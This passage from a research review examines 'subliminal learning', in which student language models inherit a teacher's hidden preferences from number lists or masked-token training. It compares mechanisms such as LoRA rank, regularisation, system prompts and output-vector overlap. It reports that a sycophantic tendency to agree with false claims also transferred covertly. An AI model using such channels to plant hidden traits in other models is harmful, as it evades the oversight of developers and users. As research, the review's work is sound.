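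They also found that transfer depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. With rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 19.9% with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT and 12.9% with no system prompt. Before this training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of answers.

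In similar experiments with cats and eagles, applying the trained changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while applying them everywhere else produced very little of it. The student had therefore learned to produce the preference in a particular context. Output vectors are the same in every context, so overlaps between them could at most help turn the learned change into an answer.

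*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the title "LoRA artifact" is too strong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need higher rates. With a separate rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased from 1. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. These figures overstate the typical difference because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, excluding students that wrote incoherent text.

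Training all the student's weights did transmit the preference strongly when the data contained 500,000 different lists. More data also resolved a disagreement about whether subliminal learning in language models needs an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Blank and colleagues had concluded that it does, but Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked with 100,000 different lists, though not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

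Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer. A rank-256 student trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference without the penalty, but with it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. This is surprising because developers normally use such penalties to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that penalties, low ranks and additional data all favour simple solutions. Memorising the lists takes more complicated changes as their number grows, while a single shift towards cats helps to predict all of them.

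This resembles the way gradient descent filled in Raul's programming language. For LoRA, a penalty on the squared entries of $A$ and $B$ favours a small nuclear norm for their product, just as training two separate matrices did in Huang and colleagues' small transformer. The lists don't determine the student's favourite animal, but the simplest change that fits them also changes it. Low-rank changes are not essential, however, because students acquired the preference without them when all their weights were trained on large datasets.

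### Measuring the link in four ways

The word "entanglement" can refer to a geometric, behavioural or causal link. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured these separately, along with whether researchers can read the animal from the hidden state. The tests used 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in two Llama 3.1 models, with no fine-tuning:

| Measurement | 8B | 70B |
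|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: correlation between animal-to-number and number-to-animal effects | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Geometry: correlation between output-vector cosine and number-to-animal effect | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Readability of the answer, averaged over depth | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| Causal control of the answer, averaged over depth | 0.254 | 0.540 |

Only geometry and causal control clearly changed between the two models. To measure causal control, Velmurugan ran the model on prompts with two different numbers, copied the hidden state at the answer position from one run into the other, and checked which number the animal's score then followed. A value of 0 means the copied state had no influence, and 1 means the score followed it fully. Halfway through the layers, the value was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, so the larger model has completed more of the relevant computation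 at the answer position by then.

Geometry predicts behaviour only weakly in both models. The correlation of 0.188 in the smaller model corresponds to about 3.5% of the variation in behaviour, and the 0.108 in the 70B model to about 1.2%. But the decline is roughly what we would expect from accidental overlap. The 70B model's hidden states have twice as many entries, so random cosines should be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If all other influences stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.13, which is within the uncertainty of the measured change. Two models are too few to test this properly, and training may also have changed the other influences.

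Velmurugan also tested two small Qwen3 models, which write each digit as a separate token, so a number's exact probability is the product of its digits' probabilities. Using that probability, the two directions of the effect were not positively correlated for three-digit numbers (−0.050 and −0.048). Pooling numbers of one, two and three digits and averaging the log probability over the digits gave positive correlations (0.097 and 0.233). Adjusting for length made these slightly negative again, so the apparent link came from average differences between short and long numbers.

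The separate digits also complicate the original evidence, because Qwen2.5 7B, the model in which "23" raised the probability of "cat" to 90%, appears to split numbers in the same way. If so, "23" has no output vector of its own that could overlap with the one for "cat". The model's layers would have to combine the two digits before the pair could affect the answer.

These findings do not show which measurement best predicts what a student learns from number lists. Velmurugan compared the measurements with published results for students trained on 16 animals. Geometry correlated with transfer at 0.56 and causal control at 0.11, but neither correlation was reliable after correcting for testing several measures. The steering results of Blank and colleagues correlated more strongly, at 0.77.

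### A masked token and its neighbours

The strongest evidence for geometry comes from a different experiment, reported in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", "owl" or a brand name, then trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities after random text for every token except the favoured one. The student's probability for the favoured token still rose. For ten brand names in the small model Pythia-410M, it reached 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. For number and animal words, it reached about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 0.8B.

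The other tokens that rose most were those whose output vectors were closest to the favoured token's. For "seven", they included "eight", "nine" and "six". To raise the scores of these neighbours, the student moves its hidden state along their vectors by some amount $\sum_j c_j u_j$. This changes the score of the masked token $t$ by

$$\sum_j c_j\,(u_t \cdot u_j),$$

which is positive when the vectors point in similar directions.

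Madl tested this by subtracting from $u_t$ its component in the span of its neighbours' vectors, which makes every dot product in the sum zero. For the brand names, the probability fell from 0.40 to at most 0.0003. Subtracting the component in a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 0.40. The edit did not affect the model's predictions on ordinary text, and in tests with number and animal words, the edited student could still learn the token from direct training.

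The edit also shortens the token's output vector, which could make it less competitive for a reason unrelated to overlap. Other experiments avoid this problem by leaving the vector alone and hiding more tokens from the student:

| Tokens hidden in addition to the favoured one | Probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 0.33 |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 0.21 |
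| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.03 |
| 100 random tokens of similar frequency | 0.49 |

Madl also ran the reverse experiment, training a student to give the token's neighbours more probability without any teacher that favoured the token. The token's own probability rose from 0.00007 to as much as 0.13. Raising the probability of random tokens of similar frequency by the same total amount had almost no effect. Together, these tests are convincing evidence that overlaps between output vectors can transmit a preference.

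These results are much weaker evidence for an accidental link between owls and numbers. "Seven" overlaps with "eight" because the two words have related meanings, and the closest neighbours of "owl" included "eagle" and other spellings of "owl". Madl also ran a version with number lists, but the hidden preference was for a digit, and nearly all of that digit's neighbours were other numbers. The digit's probability rose to only 0.017, about 110 times its starting value. Orthogonalisation again removed the effect. Madl does not claim this route is the main one in the original experiments.

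### Different routes in different experiments

The masked-token effect transfers between unrelated models better than the original owl effect does. A masked preference passed from Pythia to RedPajama 3B, which other developers had trained separately, with an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student that started from the teacher's own base model. This makes sense because separately trained models learn similar neighbours. For two versions of Pythia, the lists of a token's 40 nearest neighbours overlapped by 66% on average, measured as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Number lists transmit animal preferences weakly or not at all between unrelated models. Accidental overlaps should fail to transfer in this way, but so should any other quirk of a particular model.

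The geometric and steering accounts are also more compatible than they seem. Madl found that a single direction in the hidden state explained 99.5% of the variation across tokens in how much their scores rose, and concluded that the two accounts describe one mechanism. In the example with "owl", "087" and "412", the student learned a steering vector because of how the output vectors overlapped. The remaining disagreement about number lists is whether the unembedding or earlier layers connect the animal with the digits.

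The answer probably depends on what the student learns. Madl also trained students to agree with false claims while hiding the words for agreement and correction. The students acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree, and also hiding the neighbours of those words reduced this only to 59%. Agreeing with a false claim depends on what the user has claimed, so a student must learn more than a higher score for one word. Most of this learning seems to happen in the layers before the unembedding.

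Preferences can transfer through several routes at once in a single model. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied hidden preferences for particular answer letters in Qwen2.5 7B. Ignoring the divergence tokens during training reduced the transfer fourfold, and the geometry of the output vectors predicted which letters transferred most strongly. Steering along a direction in the late layers also controlled the preference. Each finding supports a different side of the dispute, but they are compatible.

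Experiments on small networks support the idea that overlap can transmit a preference, but they do not show that language models depend on it. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* trained students to copy a version of the ReLU toy model while ignoring one feature. The students learned the ignored feature only when the teacher used superposition. This result is almost inevitable, because without overlap the other outputs contain no information about the ignored feature. In the same project, number lists transmitted preferences in Gemma 2 9B but not in Gemma 2 2B. If accidental overlap were the whole explanation, the effect should have been stronger in the smaller model, which has fewer dimensions.

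Researchers could test this directly by applying Madl's edit to the original experiment. They would train a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls, then make the student's output vector for "owl" orthogonal to those of all the number tokens. If this edit removed the student's preference for owls and a random edit of the same size did not, the overlap between "owl" and the numbers would be necessary for the effect. If the preference remained, the connection between owls and numbers would have to lie in earlier layers.
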